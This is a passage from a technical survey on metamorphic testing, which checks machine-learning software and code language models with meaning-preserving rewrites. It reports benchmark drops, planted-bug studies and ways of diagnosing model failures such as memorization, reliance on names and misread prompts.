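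Each model made 64 attempts at every statement. From these, the researchers estimated the chance that at least one of a smaller number of attempts succeeds, with the same formula that ReCode uses for its groups of answers. For the rewritten problems, they drew one rewrite of each problem at random, calculated the average over all problems, and repeated this 20,000 times. miniF2F has two halves of 244 problems each, a validation half for use during development and a test half for the final evaluation. These are the results for eight attempts:

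| Model | Validation: original → rewritten | Change, points | Test: original → rewritten | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% → 51.6% | −6.1 | 51.7% → 47.4% | −4.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% → 53.9% | −4.7 | 52.9% → 49.5% | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% → 71.1% | −7.3 | 61.7% → 59.7% | −2.0 |

Every model did worse on the rewritten problems in both halves. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved about 18 fewer problems in the validation half and five fewer in the test half.

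The drops shrink with more attempts. At 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B still loses 4.2 points in the validation half and 2.0 in the test half. Many attempts can hide a large difference in success probability, so the smaller drops don't mean that the model is closer to success invariance. If a model proves one statement in 50% of attempts and an equivalent one in 5%, its chances of at least one success are 99.6% and 34% with eight attempts, but almost 100% and 96% with 64.

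In the averages, easier rewrites also offset harder ones. When the researchers generated further rewrites during testing, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original version of some problems but solved a rewrite in 8 of 16 attempts, or even in all 16. These differences are too large to be due to luck, and they violate success invariance far more clearly than a change of a few points in the average.

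Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger drop in the validation half to how developers select models. Developers use the validation problems to choose between versions of a model, so the version they release may depend on the original wording of those problems. Training on the same problems, or close copies, would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

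The results for models that reason before writing a proof complicate this explanation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B can also work in this way, and the researchers tested it again with 32 attempts per statement. These are the success rates for a single attempt:

| Model, with reasoning | Validation: original → rewritten | Change, points | Test: original → rewritten | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
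| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 68.8% → 65.2% | −3.6 | 58.9% → 56.0% | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 67.4% → 62.7% | −4.7 | 58.0% → 53.4% | −4.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 61.9% → 57.6% | −4.3 | 55.0% → 52.2% | −2.8 |

With reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B loses almost exactly as much in the test half as in the validation half. With eight attempts, the drops are also nearly equal, at 2.2 points in the validation half and 2.5 in the test half. If the model depends on familiar wording, it seems to do so mainly when it writes the proof without reasoning first. Over eight attempts, reasoning reduces the loss from 7.3 points to 2.2 in the validation half, but does not reduce it in the test half. All these provers are small open models, so the size of the effect in the leading systems of late 2026 is unknown.

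## Applying the same algebra to the model's own computation

Reordering and identity elements can also expose faults in the software that trains or runs a model. The tester changes the training data or the network in a way that shouldn't affect the result, then checks that the result stays the same.

This kind of software has an oracle problem too, because nobody can work out by hand what a classifier should learn from thousands of examples. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications without Test Oracles* (Murphy, 2008) lists six classes of change that often have a predictable effect: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling a set, reversing it, adding an element and removing one.

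*An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications*, by Murphy, Kaiser and Arias, reports an early test of shuffling on SVM-Light, a program that trains support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and the order of the training examples does not affect where that boundary lies. Yet with two of the three settings tested, SVM-Light learned different models from different orders, and the models ranked the same test data differently. A researcher who knew the program explained that it solves the problem in chunks and stops once the improvement becomes small, so it may never reach the best boundary. This deliberate shortcut made the results depend on the order of the data.

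### Why a nearest-neighbour prediction can't change

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. The distance between an example s and the new item t is

d(s, t) = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …),

with one term for each attribute. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, use this formula to prove several relations. If every value x becomes cx + b, with c not zero, then b cancels in each difference and every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor. The nearest examples stay nearest. Reordering the attributes only reorders the terms of a sum, and an extra attribute with the same value everywhere adds zero to it.

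Here is a case with one red and one blue example and k = 1:

| Change | New item | Red | Blue | Distance to red | Distance to blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (3, 9) | 2 | 5 |
| x → 2x + 1 | (7, 9) | (3, 9) | (7, 19) | 4 | 10 |
| Swap the attributes | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (9, 3) | 2 | 5 |
| Add a constant attribute | (3, 4, 6) | (1, 4, 6) | (3, 9, 6) | 2 | 5 |
| Multiply only the first attribute by 3 | (9, 4) | (3, 4) | (9, 9) | 6 | 5 |

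The prediction is red in every row except the last. That row breaks the condition that all attributes change in the same way. Xie and colleagues state the relation for any subset of the attributes, but their proof covers only a change to all of them. The relation for subsets would hold for a program that first rescales each attribute to a common range.

Other reasonable-sounding relations can fail even in a correct program. Suppose the seven nearest examples are three red, two blue and two green, so the prediction is red. If the tester deletes all the blue examples, the next two nearest examples replace them. If both are green, the prediction changes to green, by four votes to three. Xie and colleagues therefore separate relations that a correct program must satisfy from those that users would merely expect. For nearest neighbours, five of their 11 relations are in the second group.

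### Bugs that accuracy doesn't reveal

Xie and colleagues tested Weka, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. Its nearest-neighbour program satisfied all the necessary relations, but its naive Bayes classifier violated several. Naive Bayes estimates how likely each attribute value is within each class and multiplies the results.

One cause was that Weka rounded each value to a multiple of the average gap between neighbouring distinct training values. For the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, that gap is about 2.67, and they round to 2.67, 5.33, 8, 8 and 10.67. If the tester adds 1 to everything, the rounded training values happen to stay the same, but a new item's value of 3.5 becomes 4.5, which rounds to 5.33 instead of 2.67. The item has moved relative to the training data, so its label may change.

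The researchers also planted bugs in Weka. The relations exposed 19 of 24 bugs in the nearest-neighbour program and 20 of 26 in naive Bayes. Seven of the 11 missed bugs could not have shown up with the inputs and settings used.

One planted bug replaced `result += diff * diff` with `result = diff * diff`, so only the last attribute counted toward the distance. In the example above, the faulty program puts red at distance 0 and blue at distance 5, and correctly predicts red. After the attributes are swapped, it puts red at 2 and blue at 0, and predicts blue. Changing every x to 2x + 1 doesn't expose the bug, because red is still at distance 0.

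The experiment showed the same pattern. Reordering the attributes exposed this bug in 7.7% of input pairs, so a tester would need about 38 random pairs for a 95% chance of catching it. Adding and multiplying by constants exposed none of the nearest-neighbour bugs, but it was the most effective relation for naive Bayes, where it caught 18 bugs.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the distance bug. On simulated data with clearly separated classes, the faulty program mislabelled only 1.55% of examples, compared with 0.06% for the correct one. Five of the faulty naive Bayes programs had the same error rate as the original.

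### A support vector machine and a residual network

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, extended the method to deep learning. They tested a support vector machine that reads handwritten digits and a residual network, a type of deep network for classifying images, here in colour:

| Program | Change | What must hold |
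|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | reorder the pixels in the same way in all images | same class and score |
| | reorder the training images | same class and score |
| | add a constant to every pixel (one version only) | same class and score |
| | multiply a test image by 2 and by 3 (the other version) | equally spaced scores |
| Residual network | reorder the red, green and blue channels in all images | nearly the same error |
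| | rotate or transpose all images | nearly the same error |
| | normalize a test image in advance | same result |
| | multiply a test image by a positive constant | same result |

The fourth relation applies when the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If the weighted sum is 4 and the constant is 1, the score is 5, and doubling or tripling every pixel value changes it to 9 or 13. The last relation holds because the program subtracts each image's average pixel value and then divides by the standard deviation, so the pixels (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

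The two relations marked "nearly" are weaker. Swapping the colour channels and their matching weights leaves every sum unchanged. But the network has to learn its weights again from a random start, and training may not find the rearranged ones. Dwarakanath and colleagues relied on experiments in which working programs ended up with similar errors.

The relations caught all 12 bugs planted in the support vector machine and 8 of 16 in the residual network, or 71% overall. That figure overstates their success, because the 12 are six bugs planted in each of two versions of the program, and all six make it read the labels from the wrong column. Counting each bug once gives 14 of 22, or 64%. The relations caught none of the four bugs that altered the residual network's architecture, probably because a network with the wrong architecture can still satisfy every relation.

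The method was also slow. One training run took about ten hours on a tenth of the data, and the study needed 392 runs.

### Adding zero inside a network

Changing the network itself avoids the need to retrain it for every test. Mu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, do this with a tool called ModelMeta. It tests deep-learning frameworks, the libraries that supply the operations from which developers build networks. The simplest of its relations works like this:

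1. Take the output `p` of one layer and add its negative, which gives zero.
2. Insert a new structure, which can be one operation or a block of several layers.
3. Multiply the new structure's output by the zero.
4. Add the product to the output `r` of another layer.
5. Run the original and the enlarged network on the same input and compare their final outputs.

```python
zero = p + (-1) * p
r_new = r + zero * inserted(p)     # must equal r
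```

This is the mutation `x` → `x + 0`, with zero written in a complicated way. The framework still has to run the inserted structure, reserve memory for it and calculate its part in training, so the test can reveal a fault in any of these steps.

The other three relations make zero from two layers' outputs, `p` and `q`. They use ReLU, a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

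| Expression that must be zero | With p = 3 and q = −5 | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−(p + q)²) | ReLU(−4) = 0 | 8 |
| ReLU(abs(p + q) − abs(p) − abs(q)) | ReLU(2 − 3 − 5) = 0 | 6 |
| ReLU(abs(abs(p) − abs(q)) − abs(p + q)) | ReLU(2 − 2) = 0 | 9 |
| p + (−p) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 5 |

Three more bugs came from changes to single operations, which Mu and colleagues borrowed from earlier tools.

These relations also require all values to be finite, because in floating-point arithmetic zero times infinity is "not a number" (NaN), and adding NaN to `r` gives NaN. A correct framework can therefore fail the test if the inserted structure produces an infinite value.

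ModelMeta repeats the process for up to 100 rounds, usually building on the network from the previous round, and a learning algorithm chooses relations that make the networks more varied. Starting from 17 networks, including image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, it found bugs in three frameworks:

| Framework | Confirmed by developers | Of these, fixed | Awaiting a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
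| PyTorch | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| MindSpore | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| ONNX | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 27 | 11 | 4 |

The tool originally flagged 43 cases. The researchers discarded four and developers rejected eight, so 28% were false alarms. Some came from a badly configured test machine, and in one case the developers considered a slow run acceptable.

In one confirmed bug, the added part of a MindSpore network should have contributed zero, but the final output changed and one of the added layers produced −1,048,576. The developers attributed the error to the precision of `Mul`, the framework's multiplication operation.

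Only ten of the 31 bugs involved wrong values like this one. Fourteen were crashes, five involved memory or graphics processors, and two made programs slow. A tester can recognize a crash without comparing outputs, so for the crashes the relations were useful mainly for generating unusual networks that ought to run.

Newer tools still find many faults in this kind of software. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 previously unknown bugs in two programs that prepare networks to run efficiently. Developers confirmed 42 of these bugs. *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) changes networks according to how data moves through them, and developers confirmed 41 of its bug reports.

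### How much difference to allow

Floating-point rounding may make a correct program give slightly different results after a harmless change. The tester therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as rounding. Mu and colleagues compare two outputs number by number and take the largest difference. For (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.5001, 0.2999), that difference is 0.0001, which passes with a tolerance of 0.001 but not with 0.00001.

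A fixed tolerance works only for values of similar size. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, the next number after 1,000,000 is 1,000,000.0625, so one rounding step there is far larger than a tolerance of 0.000001. A common solution is to let the tolerance grow with the values and accept u and v as equal if

|u − v| ≤ A + B·|v|.

With A and B both set to 0.000001, the allowed difference is 0.000002 when v is 1 and about 1 when v is a million.

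To choose a tolerance, the tester can run a trusted version of the program on several equivalent inputs and measure how much the results vary. Dwarakanath and colleagues allowed a difference of only 0.000001 for the support vector machine. For the retrained residual network, they measured the standard deviation of the error across the equivalent versions of the data. It reached 4.8 for the correct program, and they set the limit at 9. A limit of 4 would have flagged the correct program, and a limit of 10 would have missed two of the eight bugs they caught, both of which scored 9.1. Mu and colleagues set separate limits for each network and each kind of bug after trial runs on the original networks. However, a fault already present in the trusted version may widen the tolerance so much that the test misses it.

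Tests must also account for random variation in training. Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random seed, which made results repeatable on a CPU but not on a GPU. *Improving the Confidence of Machine Learning Models Through Improved Software Testing Approaches* (Rehman, 2022) instead uses statistical tests to judge whether the results before and after a change differ by more than chance would explain. A correct program will still fail such a test occasionally, so the tester should repeat a failed test before reporting a bug.

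### Faulty code or a learned weakness

The relation `r + 0 = r` holds inside a network for any weights, even random ones. If the framework violates it by more than the tolerance, the likely cause is faulty code, which more training data won't fix.

A language model can give different answers for `a + b` and `b + a` even when its software has no bugs. The network receives the two expressions as different sequences of numbers, and nothing in its arithmetic guarantees that the answers will agree. The model has to learn that the expressions are equivalent, so a violation usually indicates a problem with its training.

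The same change can test either the trained model or the software that trains it, depending on where the tester applies it. If an image classifier trained on upright photographs fails on a rotated one, it hasn't learned to handle rotation. If the tester rotates every training and test image and retrains the network, the network should do about as well as before. A large difference suggests a bug in the software.

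## Finding out why a model failed

Once repeated runs have confirmed that a model fails on a mutant, the tester still doesn't know why. Researchers mostly offer five explanations, and each one calls for a different follow-up test:

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized the benchmark item | apply the same mutation to items written after the model's training | accuracy drops only on the old items |
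| It uses names as clues | give the variables misleading names | wrong answers match what the names suggest |
| It loses track of which name is which | vary how many names there are and how alike they look | failures rise with number or likeness |
| The text is unfamiliar or longer | make an equally long or odd edit that leaves the names alone | accuracy drops just as much |
| It misreads the instructions | reword the instructions and leave the item alone | the failure disappears |

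A model's wrong answer can suggest why it failed. Suppose a function called `compute_max` actually returns the sum of a list, and the benchmark's published example is `[1, 3]`, with the answer 4. The tester asks for the output on `[2, 5]`, which is 7. A model that answers 5 probably relied on the function's name, and one that answers 4 may be repeating the published answer. An answer of 2 fits neither explanation.

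One mutation can introduce several possible causes of failure. Replacing `n` with `monument` removes a conventional name, adds length and makes the program look odd, so a single follow-up test rarely identifies the cause.

### Memorized benchmark items

*RepoReasoner* (2026) tests models on code from whole projects and attributes their lower scores on rewritten versions to memorization. But the other four causes would also lower the scores. A better test compares items a model may have seen in training with items it probably hasn't.

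De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, made this comparison with two collections of Java bugs. Defects4J is old and widely copied, while GitBug-Java contains bugs from 2023. Their nine mutations included renaming with synonyms, rewriting loops and turning `a == b` into `b == a`. Each model tried each version of a bug ten times, and the researchers kept only the bugs that it had fixed at least once in their original form. These are the success rates for the three models tested on both collections:

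| Model | Defects4J: original → mutant | Bugs | GitBug-Java: original → mutant | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% → 72.4% | 409 | 68.1% → 68.4% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% → 61.9% | 349 | 50.6% → 52.4% | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% → 51.4% | 279 | 55.3% → 46.7% | 15 |

The first two models lost accuracy only on the old bugs, as expected if they had memorized those bugs. However, GPT-4o mini lost more accuracy on the new bugs than on the old ones, and 15 to 37 bugs are too few to rule out a drop of four or five points. The new bugs also date from around the training cutoffs the paper reports for these models, so some of them may be in the training data.

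Keeping only the bugs that a model had fixed exaggerates the drops, especially for weak models. Suppose a model fixes a certain bug in 5% of attempts, whether or not the code is mutated. It has a 40% chance of fixing the original at least once in ten attempts, and when it does, its measured success rate averages 12.5%. Its success rate on the mutant still averages 5%, so the measured drop is 7.5 points even though the mutation had no effect. This could explain most of the fall from 13.9% to 6.1% for StarCoder2, the weakest of the seven models in the study.

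De Koning and colleagues also measured how familiar the original code was to four open models. They used the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. It is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so familiar text has a low average. In all four models, the most familiar fifth of the bugs had the largest drop in success. In three of them, the drop grew again for the least familiar code, which suggests that unfamiliar text is a second cause.

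Low values don't prove memorization, since ordinary code in a common style is also easy to predict. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measured memorization by how sensitive models are to small changes in the prompt, and found unexpectedly little of it on Defects4J. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither study had a copy of the same model trained without the benchmark.

A more direct test is to change a program's input and check whether the model still gives the old output. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new inputs for benchmark programs so that the correct output would change. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, and counted how often a model gave the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this for 13 programs with their original names, 5 with names that all looked alike and 2 with misleading names. Llama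 4 Maverick did it for 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did. The original names seem to help GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick retrieve a stored answer. Some matches may be ordinary mistakes that happen to give the old output, but that wouldn't explain why renaming makes them rarer.

Passing a renaming test doesn't rule out memorization, because a model can remember what a program does without remembering its exact text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on certain code. They gave both versions the start of a function and ran the completions on about ten inputs. For 0.3–3.4% of the functions, only the later version reproduced the original behavior, in text that a similarity check would not have flagged. For this reason, *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*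 (2026) warns that its own results on mutated programs aren't strong evidence against memorization.

### Names as clues and names that look alike

If a model relies on what names suggest, misleading names should do the most damage. If it has trouble telling variables apart, names that look alike should be worse. Le, Pham and colleagues tested both kinds, along with placeholders such as `var1` and terms from unrelated fields such as `glucagon_d6`. Four models predicted the output of 37 complex programs from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, five times each. These are the average drops, calculated from the published scores:

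| New names | ClassEval, points | LiveCodeBench, points |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Look-alike strings | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Terms from another field | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Look-alike strings hurt performance most on average in both collections. On LiveCodeBench, they were the worst choice for every model, and misleading names were the least harmful. Confusion between similar names fits this order better than the paper's main explanation, memorization that depends on familiar names, which doesn't predict it. The strings were long runs of nearly identical characters, which may also be hard for a model to read or copy, so a cleaner test would use names of equal length that differ only in how similar they are.

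The more damaging kind of renaming varies. For the two stronger models that Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested, misleading names did far more damage than meaningless ones. A tester therefore has to look at the average score and also check whether the wrong answers match what the names suggest.

### Losing track of a variable

To follow a program, a model has to connect each name with its current value or role, which researchers call binding. The model may fail because it never made the connection, or because it made the connection but didn't use it. The output is wrong in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal activity.

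In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested whether the correct answer could be read from a model's internal activity even when the model answered wrongly. Each prompt listed eight nouns paired with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about which action word went with one of the nouns. The pairs were random, so a model couldn't have learned the answer in training. The researchers trained a probe on some of the prompts to read the answer from the model's internal activity, then applied it to other prompts. On the prompts that a model got wrong, the probe found the correct word about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words.

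The probe detected more than which words were in the prompt. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn, the probe gave the matching word about half the time on average, ranging from 11% to 98% across models. A probe that ignored the question would be right 12.5% of the time. Pushing the model's internal activity toward the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 points across eight models, far more than a push in a random direction would explain, but it also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. With fixed settings on four other small models, the push corrected at most 19% of the failures. So in some failures the model has information that its answer doesn't reflect, but about two thirds of the failures gave no sign of this.

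*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) used a similar method on code. It renamed variables and made other meaning-preserving edits until a model predicted the wrong type for a variable. It then averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the original and edited programs and added the average back. According to a summary in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, this repaired predictions that the edits had broken.

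A tester who can't see inside a model can look for the cause of a failure by varying the task. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found that Gemma 2 2B keeps track of items partly by their position in a list. In a list of ten, this worked well for the first three and the last but poorly for the six between them. If failures after renaming mostly involve variables introduced in the middle of a long list, poor tracking is a likely cause. The tester can also have the model write down the value of each variable after every line, which shows where it first goes wrong.

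### What the model keeps when names change

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (October 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens inside a model when a variable gets a neutral name. It covers five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and eleven variable roles, such as stepping through a sequence, adding up values or holding the best value found so far. For each role, the researchers took 100 variables that had it and 100 similar ones that didn't, and renamed them all.

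Renaming barely affected how well the study's probe ranked the variables, but it changed the probe's yes-or-no decisions for about 11% of the variables with the role and 12% of those without it. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) fell from 83.0% to 80.9%. Most of the information about a variable's role therefore doesn't depend on its name. However, the test was mild, because all the other names and the comments in the program stayed the same.

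The study also included edits that should change the answer. For example, a variable loses the "best so far" role when its update is changed to keep the latest value instead of the highest. The probe gave the original a higher score than the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, but still classified 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role. It apparently responds both to the role and to other features of the code that usually accompany it.

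The result also depends on where the researchers measure the model's internal activity. At the name on the left of an assignment, the probe did little better than chance at telling the original from the edited version, because a model that reads from left to right hasn't reached the deciding expression yet. After the statement, the probe was right in 86–92% of pairs. A tester who measures activity only at the variable's name could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the change.

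It is less clear whether models use this information when they write code. Removing the internal feature linked to a role changed the role in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Random changes produced such successes about as often. The study also didn't separately examine the programs on which a model had failed. Repeating the *Legible Failures* analysis on renamed programs would show whether the role was still readable when the model gave a wrong answer.

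### Unfamiliar or longer text

Many mutations lengthen a program or make it look unusual. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys evidence that longer prompts, irrelevant details and unfamiliar topics all impair reasoning, even when the logic is the same. To separate these effects from the effect of renaming, a tester can choose new names with the same number of tokens as the old ones, or add a harmless comment to the original to make it as long as the mutant. For an open model, the tester can also calculate the negative log-likelihood of both versions and check whether failures are most common where it rose most.

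The amount of work a program requires matters as well as its length. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions made while a program runs, such as each test of an `if` condition or each pass through a loop. On average, 14 models predicted the output correctly for 59% of runs with at most one decision and 34% of runs with more than 27. Programs with many decisions may also be harder in other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite trend. But a mutation that adds a condition, such as `if (true)`, may cause failures just because it adds a step.

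Testers can also narrow down the cause by doing part of the work for the model, as Hao and colleagues did when they gave models the opening of a solution.

### Misread instructions

Some failures come from the question rather than the program. CRUXEval's standard prompt shows a function and an input, and asks the model to complete a statement with the value that the function returns. It doesn't say what to write if the program crashes. Spiess and colleagues gave three models 834 inputs that cause a crash or an endless loop, then added an instruction and an example for such cases. In a separate change, they told the models to pay attention to types. These are the shares of crashes that each model identified correctly:

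| Prompt | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 14.8% | 48.6% |
| Mentions types | 73.5% | 15.6% | 81.9% |
| Mentions crashes | 88.5% | 80.6% | 98.2% |
| Mentions both | 89.9% | 81.3% | 98.9% |

With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 often failed to recognize crashes. It recognized 83% of failed dictionary lookups but only 5% of type errors. Adding one instruction and one example raised its score by 66 points, so most of these failures came from how it interpreted the task.

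### GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval

The same paper reports a result that shows how hard it can be to identify why a model failed. CRUXEval's functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, and *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the benchmark's makers kept only those an undergraduate-level programmer could work out mentally. GPT-5.2 got almost all of them right in their original form, but far fewer when anything was changed.

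Spiess and colleagues made structural changes by swapping operands, swapping blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops and inserting dead code. The transformations come from NatGen, the system whose published transformations all failed the check by Hort and colleagues. Here that matters less, because the researchers ran each mutant on the input in question and confirmed that the output was the same. For a task that asks about a single input, this check is sufficient. In a separate test, they replaced all the names with common ones drawn at random from 50 large Python projects. They also tried new inputs, and a new prompt that mentioned both types and crashes:

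| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full benchmark) | 97.20% | 99.24% | 99.24% |
| Structure | 87.92% | 76.40% | 95.79% |
| Names | 93.88% | 75.75% | 98.37% |
| Nothing (684 programs) | 96.78% | 99.12% | 99.10% |
| Inputs | 96.61% | 79.61% | 99.36% |
| Prompt | 97.08% | 76.17% | 99.42% |
| Prompt and inputs | 96.87% | 75.98% | 99.33% |

Scores for most of the 11 small open models changed little. Renaming lowered them by 1.1 to 6.5 points. The effect of structural changes ranged from a 5-point gain to an 11-point loss, with the largest losses in two Nemotron models. All the scores for structural changes correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 712, so about 88 programs seem to have had no usable mutant. The "before" scores include those programs because they cover the full benchmark, so the small models' changes could be off by a few points.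 GPT-5.2 got so few of the original programs wrong that this mismatch can't explain its drop.

GPT-5.2's scores are striking because such different changes have almost the same effect. Every altered version scores between 75% and 80%. If the model relied mainly on names, new inputs would do little harm, since they leave the names alone. If it had trouble with unusual structure, a new prompt wouldn't matter. The original benchmark with its original prompt is the exception, and there are three main ways to explain it:

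| Explanation | What it predicts | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls benchmark answers, and recall depends on the exact prompt | unpublished functions score about 75–80% even when nothing is altered | write new functions in the same style |
| Some models are better regularized | a compressed copy of a model loses less than the full version | compress an open model and compare |
| GPT-5.2 answers without reasoning by default | with reasoning switched on, altered versions score close to 99% | repeat the test at each reasoning setting |

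Recall fits these scores best. The benchmark appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* reference page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 31, 2025, so the model could have seen the answers in training. With the new prompt, the gap between original and new inputs shrank from 19.5 points to 0.2. This result is especially informative because the functions and inputs were the same as before. If recall is the cause, the model must have learned the answers together with the original prompt, which is plausible but unproven. An easy first check would be to see whether its wrong answers on the new inputs match the old outputs.

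The new prompt may also cause errors by inviting the model to report crashes. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted a crash in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. If such errors were equally common on the original inputs, they would explain about 4 of the 23 points lost there. The printed version of the new prompt also replaces one of the two worked examples and omits a phrase about incorrect functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single change.

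The researchers were surprised that GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, was steadier than GPT-5.2. They suggest that the reason may be regularization, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They suppose that Nano is quantized, meaning that it stores its parameters with fewer digits, and cite evidence that quantization has a regularizing effect. This is a guess, because Nano's construction isn't public. It is also compatible with recall as an explanation, because a poorly regularized model memorizes more.

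A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the researchers used each company's default settings, as many developers do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* guide states that the default reasoning effort is "none", so the model starts its answer without working through the problem. The guide recommends that users at this setting ask the model to outline its steps, but CRUXEval's prompt forbids any extra information. A score of 75–80% is a good result for a model that has to answer immediately.

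Default settings can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 used the same setting when it scored 99%. The most likely explanation combines the default setting with recall. Without reasoning, the model can probably work out roughly three quarters of these programs and recall most of the rest when the text is exactly as published. With reasoning, it might solve nearly all of them in any form. In *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026), three reasoning models beat three others at predicting outputs by an average of 12 points, although those models also differ in other ways. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) includes runs with reasoning switched off or set low, which is the kind of comparison needed for GPT-5.2.

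One experiment could test both parts of this account by running GPT-5.2 on published and newly written functions, each in original and renamed form, with reasoning off and on. If recall is responsible, the model will score near 99% only on the published originals when reasoning is off. If it is sensitive to the names themselves, it will also score near 99% on the new functions until the tester renames their variables.

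### Does a changed answer show a lack of understanding?

Spiess and colleagues argue that a model that truly understands a program should get the output right on every input. By the same reasoning, a model that gives different answers for two equivalent programs on the same input has failed to work out at least one of them.

That much is sound, but the model may still understand one or both versions, or have some understanding of programs in general. The argument rules this out only if understanding excludes mistakes. We don't apply that standard to people, who can understand long division and still get some divisions wrong.

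Repeated runs matter because they distinguish consistent failures from random slips, which are the kind people mostly make. But a consistent failure on one program is evidence about the model's grasp of that program, and may not extend to others. GPT-5.2 got all ten new inputs right for 56% of the programs, which suggests that it grasps some programs reliably and others poorly.

Names also carry information. Without them, a reader can still work out what a program does but may not know what it is for. Le, Pham and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarize a class that implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, it identified the game. After renaming, it accurately described updates to a grid line by line but did not identify the game. Across the ClassEval collection, its score for summarizing classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On LiveCodeBench, where most names are only a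 letter or two long, its score for summarizing functions fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. If a model did equally well without informative names, it would have to be ignoring useful evidence when it had them.

This defense is weaker when the task is to predict an output, because the code alone determines the answer. Even then, poor names hinder people. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017), 72 professional developers looked for defects in short pieces of code. They worked about 19% faster when the names were full words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. The slower work doesn't show that the developers failed to understand the code with shorter names.

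The comparison with people is limited because the developers slowed down, whereas the models gave wrong answers. People can take more time over a confusing program, so letting a model reason before it answers makes the comparison fairer. If its accuracy recovers, poor names make extra work for it, much as they do for people. If it still fails with plenty of room to reason, the evidence against it is stronger.

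The size of the drop in accuracy also matters. A CRUXEval answer can be any number, text or list, so a guess would almost never be right. After renaming, Gemini 3 Pro was still right on 98% of the programs, and even GPT-5.2 was right on 606 of 800. The new names were irrelevant, so the models can't have got those answers from them. A small drop in accuracy is therefore compatible with substantial understanding. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish unstable performance from outright failure at a task.

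Other results are much harder to reconcile with understanding. A model that gives the old output for a new input hasn't worked out what the program does with that input at all. The models that chose the wrong program nearly every time after Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped `len` and `print` were following the usual meanings of the names, even though the code explicitly swapped them.

Reordering and identity elements test understanding more strictly than renaming does. Changing `price` to `v0` removes information that a sensible reader would use, but changing `price + tax` to `tax + price` removes almost none. If a model has room to reason and repeatedly gets only `tax + price` wrong, the loss of a helpful name can't explain the failure.

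## Making a model steadier

There are four main ways to make a model less sensitive to harmless rewriting:

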